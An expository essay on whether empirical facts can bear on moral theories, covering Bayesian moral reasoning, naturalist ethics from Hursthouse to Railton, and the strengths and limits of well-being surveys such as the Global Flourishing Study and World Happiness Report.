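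The argument begins with two well-known cases in which a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. In one, you can divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one person. In the other, you can stop it only by pushing a fat man off a bridge into its path. About 70% of people think it is permissible to divert the trolley and impermissible to push the man. Nissan-Rozen is inclined to agree, but after reading many papers on the subject, he is also inclined to think there is no morally significant difference between the cases. These three claims can't all be true. Being inclined to accept all three seems to be a mistake if each claim must be accepted or rejected outright. But a Bayesian can have a credence of 2/3 in each claim and 0 in all three together, by giving a credence of 1/3 to each of the three ways in which exactly two of them are true.

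The main argument is a short proof about people who hold moral judgements outright, with no degrees of confidence. Say that someone ranks cash above clubs and clubs above a library, and then hears an argument that convinces her that the library is better than cash. Nissan-Rozen proposes three conditions on how she revises her ranking:

1. If she learns something that agrees with her ranking, she doesn't change it.
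2. If she learns something that conflicts with her ranking, she revises the ranking to fit it.
3. If she learns two things that are consistent with each other, the order in which she learns them makes no difference.

Suppose she also hears an argument that cash is better than clubs, which she already believes. If she hears it first, it changes nothing, so she ends up with the ranking that the argument for the library over cash would produce alone. If she hears it last, she must end up ranking cash above clubs. Since the order can't matter, the argument for the library over cash must leave cash above clubs even when she hears it alone. By the same reasoning, applied to an argument that clubs are better than the library, it must also leave clubs above the library. But it puts the library above cash, so she would have to rank cash above clubs, clubs above the library, and the library above cash.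 No consistent ranking can do that, so nobody can satisfy all three conditions.

A Bayesian avoids the problem because an argument can make her more confident in a judgement without making her adopt it outright. The order in which she receives evidence doesn't matter either, if we identify each piece by its likelihood ratio. Starting from a credence of 0.2, evidence with ratios of 2 and 3 takes her to 0.6 whichever comes first. Order can seem to matter because raising her credence from 0.2 to 0.4 and then to 0.6 leaves her at 0.6, while raising it to 0.6 and then lowering it to 0.4 leaves her at 0.4. Following the philosopher Hartry Field, Nissan-Rozen answers that these aren't the same two pieces of evidence in a different order, since the one that took her to 0.4 raised her credence in the first case and lowered it in the second.

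Someone who holds judgements outright could reply that she remembers how good the case for each one was, and gives up the worst supported when they conflict. That would work, but only because she would be tracking degrees of support, which is most of what Nissan-Rozen wants. It doesn't follow that these degrees must obey the laws of probability. Nissan-Rozen assumes they should, and sees no special reason why the usual arguments that ordinary beliefs should obey them would fail for moral beliefs.

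Psychologists can help determine whether people's moral confidence actually behaves like probability. In *Empirical Evidence for Moral Bayesianism*, Cohen, Nissan-Rozen and Maril tested one law of probability, which says that if exactly one of two options must be true, a person's confidence in the two must add up to 100%. Desires don't have to obey this law, since you can badly want to go to India and just as badly want to go to South America.

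The researchers gave people dilemmas with two possible outcomes. Each person rated only one of the outcomes, by moving a slider between "not at all" and "very much", so nobody could adjust one rating to fit the other. The researchers then added the average ratings for the two outcomes and measured how far the total was from 100.

In the first study, with 389 people, beliefs came closer to 100 than desires did. In the second, 355 people rated beliefs, desires or moral judgements about dilemmas such as whether to admit refugees from Africa. The average distance from 100 was 7.04 for beliefs, 10.75 for moral judgements and 16.62 for desires. Moral judgements were significantly closer to 100 than desires. They didn't differ significantly from beliefs, but a direct test of whether moral judgements and beliefs were alike was inconclusive.

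In the third study, 717 people responded only to moral dilemmas. As the researchers predicted, people wanted an outcome roughly as much as they thought it right, so even their desires came closer to adding up.

Cohen and colleagues see this as a challenge to philosophers who think that moral judgements aren't beliefs, and who therefore have to explain why the judgements add up roughly as beliefs do. But the results are averages, so the group would have looked perfectly consistent even if half the participants would have given the two sides a total of 80 and the other half 120. The question about moral judgements was also ambiguous, because it asked how far people considered an act appropriate. Someone might answer 60 because she is 60% confident that admitting the refugees is right, or because she is certain that it is right but not very important.

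None of the three studies tested how people change their moral views when they learn something, which is the subject of Bayes' rule. *Choose*, an essay on the blog Overcoming Bias, argues that people's moral views don't change in a Bayesian way. A Bayesian can't expect her credence in a claim to rise, because she would have raised it already, so her changes of mind should look roughly like a random walk. According to the essay, moral change usually doesn't look like that. A Bayesian should also reach the same conclusions whatever order she gets her evidence in. According to the essay, this probably doesn't describe people who absorb one culture's morals as children and learn about others later.

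This casts doubt on the credences people start with. If the official gives the autonomy view 0.35 mainly because she grew up among people who prized independence, applying Bayes' rule perfectly to the news about the villages won't correct for that. The rule can still be a sound standard for how people should reason, just as arithmetic is still sound when people make mistakes in it.

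## Moral theories that facts about human life can count for or against

The official had to add a bridge premise to her three moral views because none of them implied that people who live by a correct view do well. Other moral theories already contain a bridge premise. For example, if a theory defines a virtue as a trait that people need to live well, it implies that research on who lives well is also research on which traits are virtues.

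Many of these theories are forms of ethical naturalism. Naturalists think people can investigate moral facts by broadly scientific methods (*Moral Naturalism*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2006).

A surprising finding can count against such a theory, or only against something its supporters expected it to imply. Suppose someone has a credence of 0.6 in the theory that virtues are whichever traits people need to flourish, and a credence of 0.95 that honesty is a virtue. She then learns that people don't need honesty to flourish, so the two claims can't both be true. If she had treated them as independent, and gives the finding a probability of 0.5 if the theory is false, her credence in the theory should fall to 0.13, and her credence that honesty is a virtue only to 0.83. Someone who began with a credence of 0.95 in the theory and 0.6 that honesty is a virtue would keep the theory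 and give up the belief that honesty is a virtue.

### Virtue as what people need to flourish

Philippa Foot and Rosalind Hursthouse, who revived Aristotle's approach to ethics, start from how we judge other living things. An oak is defective if its roots are shallow, and so is a wolf that hunts alone, because wolves live by hunting in packs. Hursthouse thinks human life has four ends: survival, reproduction, enjoyment with freedom from pain, and the good functioning of the group. Human beings are distinctive in pursuing these ends by reasoning about how to act.

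Her bridge premise is that a virtue is "a character trait a human being needs for eudaimonia", Aristotle's word for flourishing. Copp and Sobel, in *Morality and Virtue*, take her to mean that being needed for flourishing is what makes a trait a virtue, not just a sign that it is one. She also claims that the virtues benefit the person who has them. Foot had defended a similar view in an early essay. As Rusch (2023) explains, Foot thought that nobody needs a reason to do what is pleasant, but that the question "Why be just?" requires an answer that connects justice with what people want and need.

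So evidence that honest people do better than they would if they were dishonest supports the belief that honesty is a virtue, and evidence that they do worse counts against it. A few exceptions don't matter much. Hursthouse compares virtue to a doctor's advice to stop smoking, drink moderately and exercise. Some people follow the advice and get lung cancer anyway, and one Frenchwoman smoked until she was 115 and lived to 120, but the advice is still good. Similarly, courage may get you maimed, and some Nazis escaped to South America with stolen wealth and felt no guilt. Hursthouse claims that no other way of living is more likely to go well than a virtuous one.

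Copp and Sobel object that she has mostly compared virtue with wickedness, when the harder comparison is between full virtue and slightly less. A person with no virtues at all will clearly struggle to keep friends. But if a promising student wants to leave university to do social work somewhere desperately poor and dangerous, most loving parents would recommend a bit more selfishness. In a slave society, someone who goes along with slavery might have a long life full of love and achievement, while someone who speaks out faces hostility or worse.

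They suggest a reply on Hursthouse's behalf. In a country that imprisoned non-smokers as counter-revolutionaries, smoking might be good for your health, but not smoking is still healthier in general. This reply deals with the slave society if such societies are unusual, but not with the student, because the student's parents aren't living in unusual times.

In *It Ain't Necessarily So*, Arpaly makes this point about ordinary life with the example of a morally mediocre person, who bends the truth and buys exactly one box of fundraising cookies, but wouldn't leave anyone to die after a car crash. Arpaly thinks that good lives depend heavily on caring about one's own well-being, loving particular people, and having absorbing pursuits. A mediocre person can have all of these. If she would gain nothing by becoming more virtuous, the comparison between virtue and health fails, because a person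 with mediocre health habits has a reason to give up her weekend cigarettes.

In *Are moral people happier?*, Sun, Wu and Goodwin measured people's moral character by reputation rather than self-report. They chose which traits to measure by asking people in the United States which ones were most relevant to morality. The answers were compassion, respectfulness, honesty, fairness, loyalty and dependability, according to Psyche's *Are morally good people any happier or sadder than others?*. Friends, coworkers and acquaintances then rated the participants on these traits. Across three studies in the US and China, people with better reputations tended to be happier, according to ZME Science's *Goodness gracious new study finds moral people are happier*.

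This is some support for Hursthouse, and the opposite result would have been a problem for her view. But happy people may find it easier to be kind, or may simply make a better impression. *Measuring Overall Moral Goodness* also warns that measures of general morality are less valid than measures of most other psychological traits. A correlation between character and happiness also doesn't answer Arpaly, since it could hold even if all the benefit came from not being awful.

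Another objection is that much of what is characteristic of humans is bad. People destroy their environment, fight ideological wars and care mainly about a small circle of family and friends. Followers of Aristotle usually reply that the characteristic human life is guided by reason, and that fighting ideological wars isn't reasonable. Hursthouse accepts that this reply makes the account of human nature ethical and not just biological.

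The reply protects the theory, but it makes evidence less relevant. If "flourishing" means "living reasonably", and living reasonably includes being just, no survey could show that just people fail to flourish. Mason (2017) defends the connection between virtue and flourishing by arguing that parents benefit their children by teaching them virtue, because virtue gives the children a status that a good life requires. We also couldn't find out whether a good life requires that status by asking virtuous people how they feel.

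### Goodness as a cluster of human goods

In *How to Be a Moral Realist*, Boyd compares goodness to health. Health is a set of conditions rather than any single observable thing, such as rosy cheeks, and these conditions tend to occur together because each helps to maintain the others. For example, sleeping well makes it easier to exercise, which in turn improves sleep.

Boyd thinks that human goods form a cluster of this kind. They satisfy important needs, which probably include love and friendship, cooperative work, control over one's own life, art, intellectual activity and physical recreation. In moderation, each supports the others. Social arrangements also help to hold the cluster together, and Boyd suggests democracy, education and rules of courtesy as examples. His bridge premise is that these goods and whatever unifies them define moral goodness, so an action, policy or trait is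 good to the extent that it promotes them.

On Boyd's account, evidence that friendship makes people better able to run their own lives would support including both friendship and autonomy in the cluster of goods that "goodness" refers to. A custom that met one need by regularly frustrating the others would look bad. If human goods mostly undermined each other, the account itself would be in trouble, because no such cluster would exist. Boyd admits that his account depends on optimistic empirical claims about human potential.

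One objection is that human goods conflict. A composer may neglect her children to finish an opera, and close-knit villages can be stifling. Boyd replies with a comparison to car design. A good engineer balances the competing aims of economy, performance and comfort, and better technology lets people have more of all three. Similarly, a city that provides childcare might make it easier to be both a composer and a decent parent. This seems right up to a point, but it is a prediction about what better institutions could achieve, and it could be false for some pairs of goods.

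The theory also leaves some comparisons without an answer. It may be indeterminate whether a man with a bad knee is healthier than a man with mild asthma, even when doctors know everything about both. Boyd expects similar gaps in morality. Even if the official learned everything about how cash and clubs would affect people's independence and friendships, there might still be no fact about which programme was better.

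### Neglected interests and unrest

Railton begins with what is good for a single person. In his example, a traveller called Lonnie feels terrible because he is dehydrated, though he doesn't know it. A fully informed version of Lonnie would want him to drink clear fluids, so drinking them is good for him. Critics reply that knowing everything might leave a person so depressed or deranged that his advice would be worthless. Another objection is that good advice depends on what is good for Lonnie, not the other way round. Railton avoids this second objection by denying that Lonnie's good depends on the advice. On his view, facts about Lonnie's body and circumstances explain why a well-informed adviser would recommend clear fluids.

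*Moral Realism* (Railton, 1986) defines what is morally right as what people would rationally approve of if they were fully informed and counted everyone's interests equally. Railton calls this social rationality. It can help explain events as an engineering standard does. If a roof collapses under snow, someone might explain that the rafters ought to have been thicker, which is informative because roofs that don't meet the standard tend to collapse.

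Railton thinks a society that neglects a group's interests risks unrest, though such societies don't always collapse. Members of the group may become alienated or stop respecting authority, even if everyone, including them, still believes the society is just. When they gain the means to organise, they press for their interests to count. Over time, this pressure can push the society's norms towards social rationality.

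We would expect the social pressure Railton describes to work best where almost everyone can hurt everyone else. Consistent with this, rules against theft, aggression and promise-breaking became established more readily than rules against slavery or the subordination of women. But plantation slavery in the Americas appeared late in history and lasted for hundreds of years. Railton mentions this himself, and claims at most an uneven trend towards including groups that can mobilise. Children and future generations can't mobilise at all, so they depend on other people identifying with them.

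It is hard to say what would count against Railton's theory. A neglected group's rebellion supports it, but a group that doesn't rebel may just be too scattered, too frightened or too used to its position. Railton accepts that a proper theory would have to specify when neglect leads to unrest. Until it does, a quiet, unequal society is almost as likely if he is wrong as if he is right, so it is hardly evidence either way. It would count seriously against the theory if researchers specified the conditions in advance and then found that neglected groups who met them were no more prone to unrest than anyone else.

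Even good evidence for the mechanism wouldn't settle whether everyone's interests should count equally. A defender of aristocracy could agree that peasants revolt when landlords ignore their interests, and conclude that landlords need stronger forces to suppress revolts. Railton can answer that the moral point of view counts everyone's interests equally, but that answer comes from his definition of rightness, not from the history of revolts. He also concedes that someone who doesn't care about other people's interests may have no reason to do what is right. Many philosophers think that a standard people may have no reason to follow is not morality.

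### Harris's science of values

Sam Harris, a neuroscientist and popular writer, makes the stronger claim in *The Moral Landscape* (2010) that science can determine human values. He asks readers to imagine a world in which every conscious creature suffers as much as possible for as long as possible. He thinks this world is bad if anything is, and that every step away from it is an improvement. He concludes that values are facts about the well-being of conscious creatures, which depends on brains and on the world, and that scientists can study both.

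For Harris, the relevant findings are about what makes conscious creatures better or worse off. On his view, it is wrong for teachers to hit children if those children grow up more anxious and no better behaved, but it wouldn't be wrong if hitting them reliably made their lives and everyone else's better.

Critics objected that no experiment shows that well-being is what matters. Ryan Born, a philosophy teacher, made this argument in the essay that won a contest Harris had set up for his critics. Harris replied that every science rests on values it can't prove. Physicists can't give someone who doesn't respect evidence a reason to respect it, and doctors don't have to prove that health is worth having before they treat anyone.

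This is a fair defence of starting with an assumption, but Harris needs a stronger assumption than the one his thought experiment supports. Almost every moral theorist agrees that the greatest possible misery for everyone would be bad. A believer in rights can agree and still deny that only well-being matters, or that it is permissible to sacrifice one person to make a thousand others happier. Neuroscience might help us measure how much the one would lose and the thousand would gain, but it wouldn't show whether we should add those losses and gains together.

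### What people would endorse after reflection

Another family of views makes value depend on what people would endorse if they thought carefully and knew enough. Anti-realists, who deny that there are moral truths independent of anyone's attitudes, can use this idea to explain what moral uncertainty is about. The anti-realist Lukas Gloor holds that someone who wonders how much animals matter can be wondering what she would value if she were perfectly wise and informed. The bridge premise is that whatever she would conclude under those conditions counts as right for her.

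The relevant facts are then facts about how the official's reflection would go. If she would reach the autonomy view no matter which books she read first or whom she talked to, that is evidence that she should hold it now. If she would reach it after starting with Mill, but would reach the relationship-centred view after starting with Confucius, her values are to that extent under-defined.

Gloor suspects that many people are partly in the second position. Anyone who reflects has to decide which arguments to consider, whose advice to trust and when to stop, and she can't settle all of those decisions by gathering more information. He compares doing good with being athletically fit. A marathon runner and a sprinter train for very different bodies, and neither has misunderstood fitness. Similarly, he thinks, a person can commit to one view of what doing good means while knowing that equally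 thoughtful people will choose another.

The official's 0.35 credence in the autonomy view would then be her confidence that she would end up endorsing it. If there is no fact about which view she would end up endorsing, part of that number measures indecision rather than doubt about a fact. She could still divide the budget between her views, but only as a way of coping with being undecided.

Gloor also argues that moral uncertainty doesn't fit with confidence in moral realism. He thinks we could be sure that there is a single correct morality only if we saw the alternatives clearly enough to tell which one is correct. A realist might reply that we can be sure π has a thousandth digit without knowing what it is. But every mathematician accepts a method for calculating the digits of π, and nobody has a comparable method for ethics, so the realist has less reason to be confident.

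One proposal on the forum LessWrong is to set aside the dispute about realism by asking questions that psychologists could in principle answer. Can arguments lead people to radically different moral views that they are satisfied with? Could some series of arguments bring everyone to the same view? Would other arguments, just as acceptable to them, have led them to a different one? The answers were meant to help people decide what values to give a very powerful AI.

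One reader pointed out that some arguments might persuade a person to change her view and others might persuade her to change it back, so she would never settle. Another observed that some people might prefer their first reactions to any conclusion they would reach by reasoning. The author accepts that we would still need value judgements about which kinds of deliberation are good. Without them, research could show only that one process leads to kindness and another to cruelty, and a skilled manipulator's success would count as much as a good argument.

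### Stability and the acceptance of rules

Some theories rely on factual claims even though they don't identify moral facts with natural ones. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls argued that principles of justice should be stable, meaning that people who grow up under them should come to want to uphold them. He thought this would happen through reciprocity, as children come to love parents who love them, then trust friends and colleagues who do their share, and eventually support institutions that have treated them and their friends well.

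The bridge premise is that, other things being equal, principles are better if living under them gives people the motives to uphold them. Evidence that people return fair treatment would support Rawls's principles. He thought utilitarianism would do worse because it may require those who already have least to accept even less so that others can gain more, and few people have enough sympathy for that. If psychologists found that most people accept such sacrifices willingly, one of his arguments against utilitarianism would fail.

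Cohen, who denied that fundamental principles depend on facts, objected that stability has nothing to do with what justice is. A diet that everyone abandons after a week might still be the healthiest one. Rawls's defenders can reply that he wanted principles for people to live by together, and principles that people would abandon don't serve that purpose. This is a good reply for anyone designing a constitution, but it doesn't show that an unstable society was less just while it lasted.

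Rule consequentialists believe that an act is wrong if it breaks the code of rules whose general acceptance would have the best consequences. In Brad Hooker's version, we judge a code by what would happen if about 90% of each new generation internalized it, including the effort and harm involved in teaching it to them. A rule that everyone must give away all their spare income might do a lot of good if people followed it, but a less demanding rule could be better if getting people to accept the stricter one would take years of miserable indoctrination. Such facts count for or against particular rules without changing the theory.

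Facts about human life can also count against rule consequentialism. Hooker supports the theory largely because he thinks it agrees with moral convictions we confidently hold after reflection. If research showed that the best code of rules would let officials frame innocent people, someone who was sure this is wrong would have to lower her credence in the theory, just as the finding about honesty lowered credence in the theory of virtue.

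The usual objection to rule consequentialism is that it makes no sense to care about consequences and then obey a rule when breaking it would do more good. Hooker answers that his theory doesn't start from a commitment to maximise the good, and that the best argument for it is that it agrees with our moral convictions. He adds that the best code would include a rule about preventing disasters. These answers make the theory more coherent, but they also make it depend more on what the best code contains, which nobody has worked out in detail.

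### Whether moral facts explain anything

Gilbert Harman argued that we never need moral facts to explain what we observe. In his example, you see teenagers torturing a cat and judge that they are acting wrongly. Your upbringing and feelings about cats explain that judgment. Rule consequentialists and followers of Rawls can accept his argument, because they use ordinary facts about psychology and don't claim that wrongness causes anything. Most anti-realists agree with Harman. But Boyd and Railton compare ethics with science, so they need moral facts to explain something.

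Nicholas Sturgeon argued that moral facts can help explain what people do and believe. His example was Hitler, whose evil character explains both what he did and why we condemn him for it. David Brink argued that oppression explains the protests against apartheid in South Africa better than a list of the laws the government imposed on black people. There would still have been protests if the laws had been slightly different but equally oppressive.

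Sinclair (2011), in *The Explanationist Argument For Moral Realism*, compares this with an explanation of why a glass flask cracked. Saying that the contents were at 100°C is more informative than describing how each molecule inside was moving, because the flask would have cracked at that temperature however the molecules had moved. Sinclair accepts that moral explanations can be good in this way, but denies that this is enough to establish moral realism. Leiter (2001), in *Moral facts and best explanations*, argues that nobody has shown that moral facts belong in the best explanation of the world.

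In quoting Brink, Sinclair replaces "racial oppression" with "injustice", and the difference matters. Racial oppression clearly helps to explain the protests. A supporter of apartheid could have admitted that the laws kept black people down and made them angry, but he would have denied that this was unjust. Injustice caused the protests only if it is the same thing as neglecting people's interests, as Railton's theory implies. So the protests are strong evidence that the government was neglecting people's interests, but much weaker evidence for Railton's theory of what makes that wrong.

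### Moral Twin Earth

Boyd thinks the word "good" refers to a cluster of human goods because that cluster regulates how people use the word, much as water regulates how people use the word "water". He doesn't claim that "good" means "belonging to a cluster of human goods", so Moore's open question doesn't refute him. Hilary Putnam had imagined a planet, Twin Earth, where a different chemical fills the rivers and comes out of the taps. When people there call it "water", they are using the word for that chemical, not making a mistake about H2O.

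Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons imagined a Moral Twin Earth, where something different regulates the use of moral words. Suppose people here use "good" for whatever promotes the cluster, while people there use it for whatever preserves social rank. They praise what they call good, and try to do it. If they said it was good to beat a disobedient servant and we denied it, Boyd's theory seems to imply that we wouldn't be disagreeing with them, any more than we disagree about water, though surely we would be.

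Some philosophers reply that people's reactions to these imaginary planets are too unstable to prove much. Boyd could also give up his account of how moral words refer, but he would then need another way to tell which natural facts are the moral ones. The objection threatens his step from "these things support each other" to "this is what everyone ought to promote", but not his claims about friendship, control and democracy.

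Other theories are less vulnerable to this problem. Foot and Hursthouse can allow that rational wolves would have different virtues from ours, because what makes a wolf good differs from what makes a human being good. That reply doesn't help if the visitors are human. Gloor can accept that two groups might reflect perfectly and still want different things. Rule consequentialists can say that the people who approve of the beating are simply wrong, though they can't prove it by studying how those people use the word "good".

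### Disputes that these facts leave open

The sociologist Philip Gorski has argued that social scientists can discover what human flourishing is and use their findings to guide policy. Sabl (2013), in *Whose Flourishing?*, replies that they can agree on very little about it. Anyone can see that a person is starving, seriously ill or being tortured, and that this is bad. That much agreement is enough to condemn genocide and deliberate famine. Beyond this, Sabl thinks, people rely on their own views about how to live.

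Sabl's main example is two philosophers who both consider themselves Aristotelians. Martha Nussbaum's list of central human goods includes health, bodily integrity, political voice and the protection of other species. John Finnis's list has none of these, but includes religion. They disagree partly about whether human beings have souls with needs of their own, and Sabl doubts that any observation could settle that.

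Choosing a single measure of flourishing doesn't help. The sociologist Émile Durkheim treated suicide as a sign that something had gone wrong in a society. Sabl points out that if a low suicide rate were the test of flourishing, the Greeks in 2011 would have been flourishing five times as much as the French. He thinks insightful accounts of flourishing are controversial, and that accounts tend to be vague when everyone accepts them.

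He may slightly overstate the disagreement. Nussbaum's and Finnis's lists both include life, play, practical reason and some form of friendship, so they share more than the absence of torture. But the two philosophers understand practical reason very differently, and agreeing that friendship is good doesn't settle how much of something else to give up for it.

Several disputes between moral theories are of this kind. Railton admits that his historical evidence is too coarse to distinguish his theory from close rivals, such as one that gives extra weight to fair distribution or one that counts only pleasure as good. More detailed evidence might help if the rivals predicted different patterns of unrest, but a theory that gives priority to the worst off needn't predict anything about unrest. Evidence about who gets hurt also doesn't settle whether hurting one person to spare five is permissible,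 or whether a hen's interests count as much as a child's.

Someone who believes in strict duties can accept every finding that supports Boyd's cluster and still insist that promises bind even when keeping them makes everyone worse off, because she rejects the bridge premise. The official, by contrast, already gives some credence to views on which pleasure, independence and close relationships matter. Research could show her that clubs which let members choose their own activities provide more of all three. But if it showed that people in her city must give up some independence to have close relationships with their neighbours, she would still have to decide how much independence those relationships are worth.

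## What well-being research measures and what its findings presuppose

The official can look up how people answered survey questions about their lives, but not how much close relationships are worth to people in her city. Researchers ask several kinds of question, and the answers don't always match.

### The main instruments

Researchers can measure feelings directly by interrupting people at random moments and asking how happy they feel. This takes a lot of effort, so large surveys usually ask about the previous day instead. The Gallup World Poll, which typically interviews about 1,000 people a year in each of more than 140 countries, asks "Did you experience the following feelings during a lot of the day yesterday?" People answer yes or no for enjoyment, worry, sadness, anger and a few other feelings.

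The same poll asks people to evaluate their lives. They imagine a ladder with steps numbered from 0 to 10, where the top is the best possible life for them and the bottom is the worst, and say which step they are on. Other surveys ask, "Overall, how satisfied are you with life as a whole these days?"

Multi-domain scales have separate questions about several parts of life. *The Global Flourishing Study* (VanderWeele, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) defines flourishing as how close a person's life is to being good in every aspect, including the setting they live in. Its index is the average of people's ratings on twelve questions, two each on happiness, health, meaning, character, relationships and financial security. For example, people rate from 0 to 10 how strongly they agree with "I understand my purpose in life".

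Each instrument roughly suits one of the three standard accounts of well-being.

| Instrument | What it asks | Account it fits best |
|---|---|---|
| Feelings | Did you worry a lot yesterday? | Hedonism |
| Life evaluation | Which step of the ladder are you on? | Desire theory |
| Multi-domain scale | Do you understand your purpose in life? | Objective list theory |

None of these measures exactly matches the corresponding theory of well-being. Gallup counts learning something interesting as a positive feeling, but a hedonist would count it only if it was enjoyable. On the ladder, people judge their lives by their own standards, which suits desire theory, but they can be wrong about whether they are getting what they want, as when a man puts himself on step nine without knowing that his business partner is robbing him.

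An objective list theorist who counts friendship as a good wants to know whether people have friends. VanderWeele's index measures whether people are content with their friendships, and a lonely person with low expectations could report being content. Respondents also rate their own character by saying how true it is that they always act to promote good, and very good people might well give themselves lower scores than hypocrites do.

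### Results from the two largest surveys

The Global Flourishing Study is designed to survey the same people every year for five years. Its first wave, mostly in 2023, covered 202,898 people in 22 countries and territories on six continents. Indonesia had the highest average on the twelve-question index, at 8.10, and Japan had the lowest, at 5.89. The United States averaged 7.11 and the United Kingdom 6.79.

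The study has since added mainland China, which brought the total to 207,919 people. *Cohort update* (Padgett, Cowden and colleagues, 2026) reports that 62.0% of them took part in the second wave and 53.6% in the third. In Hong Kong, only 12.9% took part in the third.

The World Happiness Report ranks countries by their average position on the ladder over three years. In the Wellbeing Research Centre's *World Happiness Report 2026* (2026), Finland came first for the ninth year in a row, with a score of 7.764. Costa Rica came fourth, the highest rank ever for a Latin American country. Afghanistan came last of 147 countries, with 1.45.

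These two surveys can rank the same country very differently. Sweden is in the top six on the ladder but thirteenth of 22 on the flourishing index, and eighteenth without the two questions about money. So a government looking for a country to imitate would choose differently depending on which survey it read.

Padgett, Felton and colleagues (2026), in *Life Satisfaction is More Strongly Correlated with Flourishing Than Cantril's Ladder*, used the first wave to compare the ladder with the life satisfaction question. In all 22 countries, satisfaction was more closely related to the other eleven questions in the index than the ladder was. One explanation is that the ladder makes people think about money and status, and other researchers have found that people answering it do think mainly about these things. But the survey results only partly support this explanation, because in 14 of the 22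 countries satisfaction was also more closely related to the financial questions. The survey also reminded people of the ladder before the index questions, so the image of the ladder alone can't explain the difference.

### Findings that hold across measures

People with someone to rely on do better on almost every measure. In *International evidence on happiness and social media*, a chapter of the World Happiness Report, Helliwell, Aknin and colleagues (2026) compared national averages from 2005 to 2025. Countries where more people said they had relatives or friends to count on in trouble had higher ladder scores, more positive feelings and fewer negative ones. Objective list theorists usually count friendship as a good whatever surveys find. Friendship therefore has support on all three accounts, and someone who can't decide between them can still use the finding.

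Unemployment is similar. In the Global Flourishing Study, people with an employer averaged 7.20 on the index, and unemployed people looking for work averaged 6.51. The results were broadly similar without the questions about money, and earlier research on life satisfaction had found the same pattern. But the gap was 1.50 points in the United States and only 0.09 in Kenya, so the American figure would be a poor guide for policy in Kenya.

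Adults who said they were abused as children scored about a third of a point lower on the index, after the researchers adjusted for other childhood circumstances, and reported less meaning. But they were more likely to volunteer, give to charity and help strangers. If generosity is part of a good life, they are doing better in that respect. Nobody would conclude that abuse is good for children, but a list of goods isn't much use without some idea of how much each one matters.

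### Findings that depend on the measure

The measures differ most clearly on income. In Helliwell and colleagues' figures, doubling a country's income per person goes with a rise of about 0.2 steps on the ladder, if the other factors they considered stay the same. But they found no detectable link between income and how often people had positive or negative feelings. In the Global Flourishing Study, people in richer countries reported less meaning in their lives. VanderWeele and colleagues think the decline of religion in rich countries may explain much of this pattern, but say that their data can't establish this.

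A desire theorist who trusts the ladder will see economic growth as progress. A hedonist will find little support for that view in these figures, except that people in richer countries usually live longer and so have more time to enjoy themselves. An objective list theorist who counts meaning as a good will worry that growth might reduce it. If the official consulted only the ladder, her choice of questionnaire would settle a dispute between theories of well-being, probably without her noticing.

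The surveys also disagree about age. In the World Happiness Report, people born since 1997 typically rate their lives higher than older generations do, although young people's ratings have fallen sharply in the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. On the flourishing index, people aged 18 to 24 average 7.05 and people over 80 average 7.36. Physical health gets worse with age, but older people report more meaning and inner peace.

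Part of this disagreement probably comes from the choice of countries, since in the Global Flourishing Study even life satisfaction is somewhat higher late in life. The rest depends on what the questions cover. An official deciding whether to open clubs for young adults or for pensioners could find a respectable survey to support either. She should survey people in her own city and report feelings, satisfaction and meaning separately.

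### Correlation and cause

An increase of ten percentage points in the share of people with someone to count on goes with a rise of 0.28 steps on the ladder. On the same figures, a country's income per person would have to reach 2.6 times its present level for an equal gain. This comparison makes clubs look like a very inexpensive way to raise ladder scores.

It would be a mistake to fund clubs on the basis of these figures, which compare whole countries and come from a survey that asked about relatives and friends, not clubs. People in countries with strong families may also differ in other ways that make them happy. Causation could also run the other way, because cheerful people make friends more easily. Helliwell and colleagues expect influences in both directions among most of the factors they studied.

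The World Happiness Report tested whether its results arise because people in a good mood give rosy answers to every question. It split each country's respondents randomly into two groups and used one group's answers about support, freedom, generosity and corruption to predict the other group's ladder scores. The relationships weakened by less than 6%, which suggests that individual moods explain little of the result. The test can't rule out the effect of national habits, because if people in one country tend to answer every question positively, both groups will do so.

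VanderWeele and colleagues are equally cautious about their comparisons of married and divorced people, and of people with and without jobs. They call these comparisons purely descriptive. They make a slightly stronger claim for the childhood results, because childhood comes first. But the adults were describing their childhoods from memory, and unhappy adults may remember more unhappiness. This bias could explain the whole link with abuse only if people's present state affected their memories at least as strongly as abuse appears to affect their lives.

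Something the survey didn't ask about might also cause both the abuse and the later unhappiness. VanderWeele and colleagues calculated that, to explain the link between them, such a factor would have to be associated with both by a risk ratio of at least 1.74, over and above everything they had measured. This means roughly that the abuse and the unhappiness would each have to be at least 1.74 times as likely when the factor was present. The researchers consider some of their results moderately robust by this test. But a parent's alcoholism, for example, might be that closely related to both.

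Later waves will help, because researchers can see whether people's lives changed after they married, lost a job or joined a church. But they will have to allow for the people who dropped out. Those who left before the second wave were younger when the study began (41 on average, compared with 49 for those who stayed), less educated and more often unemployed. Statisticians can give more weight to the remaining participants who resemble those who left, but they can't be sure that the two groups had similar experiences. A trial like the one the official read about, with clubs in only some neighbourhoods, would be better evidence about clubs than any of this, especially if the city chose the neighbourhoods at random.

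### What a seven means

Two people who both answer seven on a rating scale may not mean the same thing. Translation and local habits, such as avoiding the ends of a scale, make answers even harder to compare. For this reason, VanderWeele and colleagues warn readers not to treat their list of countries as a ranking. Japan scores low even on questions with only two possible answers, so a habit of choosing middling numbers doesn't fully explain its low scores. Tanzania is more puzzling because, compared with other countries, it does relatively well when people rate their own mental health but relatively badly on a question about feeling depressed.

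Even the same person may mean different things by "seven" at different times. Suppose a woman loses the use of her legs, and a year later she rates her life a seven, as she did before the accident. Psychologists call a return like this adaptation, but it could have happened in several ways. She may enjoy her days as much as she used to. She may feel worse, but now use "seven" for what she would once have called a five. Or she may have stopped wanting to climb mountains and started wanting things she can still do.

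Her survey score is the same in all three cases. A hedonist would say that she has recovered in the first case and that the survey is misleading in the second. The third case raises the earlier dispute again, about people who are content after giving up their ambitions.

This problem is most troubling for people who have never had much. The economist Amartya Sen argued that people who live with poverty or subordination for a long time often learn to want only what they can realistically get. Philosophers call the resulting desires adaptive preferences. A woman who grew up expecting never to go to school, own property or choose her husband may sincerely say she is satisfied with her life. If the official relied on such answers, she would conclude that the poorest people needed cash least.

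This is a serious objection to using satisfaction as evidence, and simple desire theory is the most vulnerable to it. A desire theorist can respond by counting only the desires people would have if they knew their options and had grown up with more of them, but no questionnaire measures those. A hedonist can say that if the woman really enjoys her life, she is harmed only to the extent that she would have enjoyed another one more. Objective list theorists can say directly that she has missed out on knowledge and freedom. As *Towards a Less Ideal Theory About Well-being* points out, objective accounts imply that a friend or a doctor may know better than you do how well off you are.

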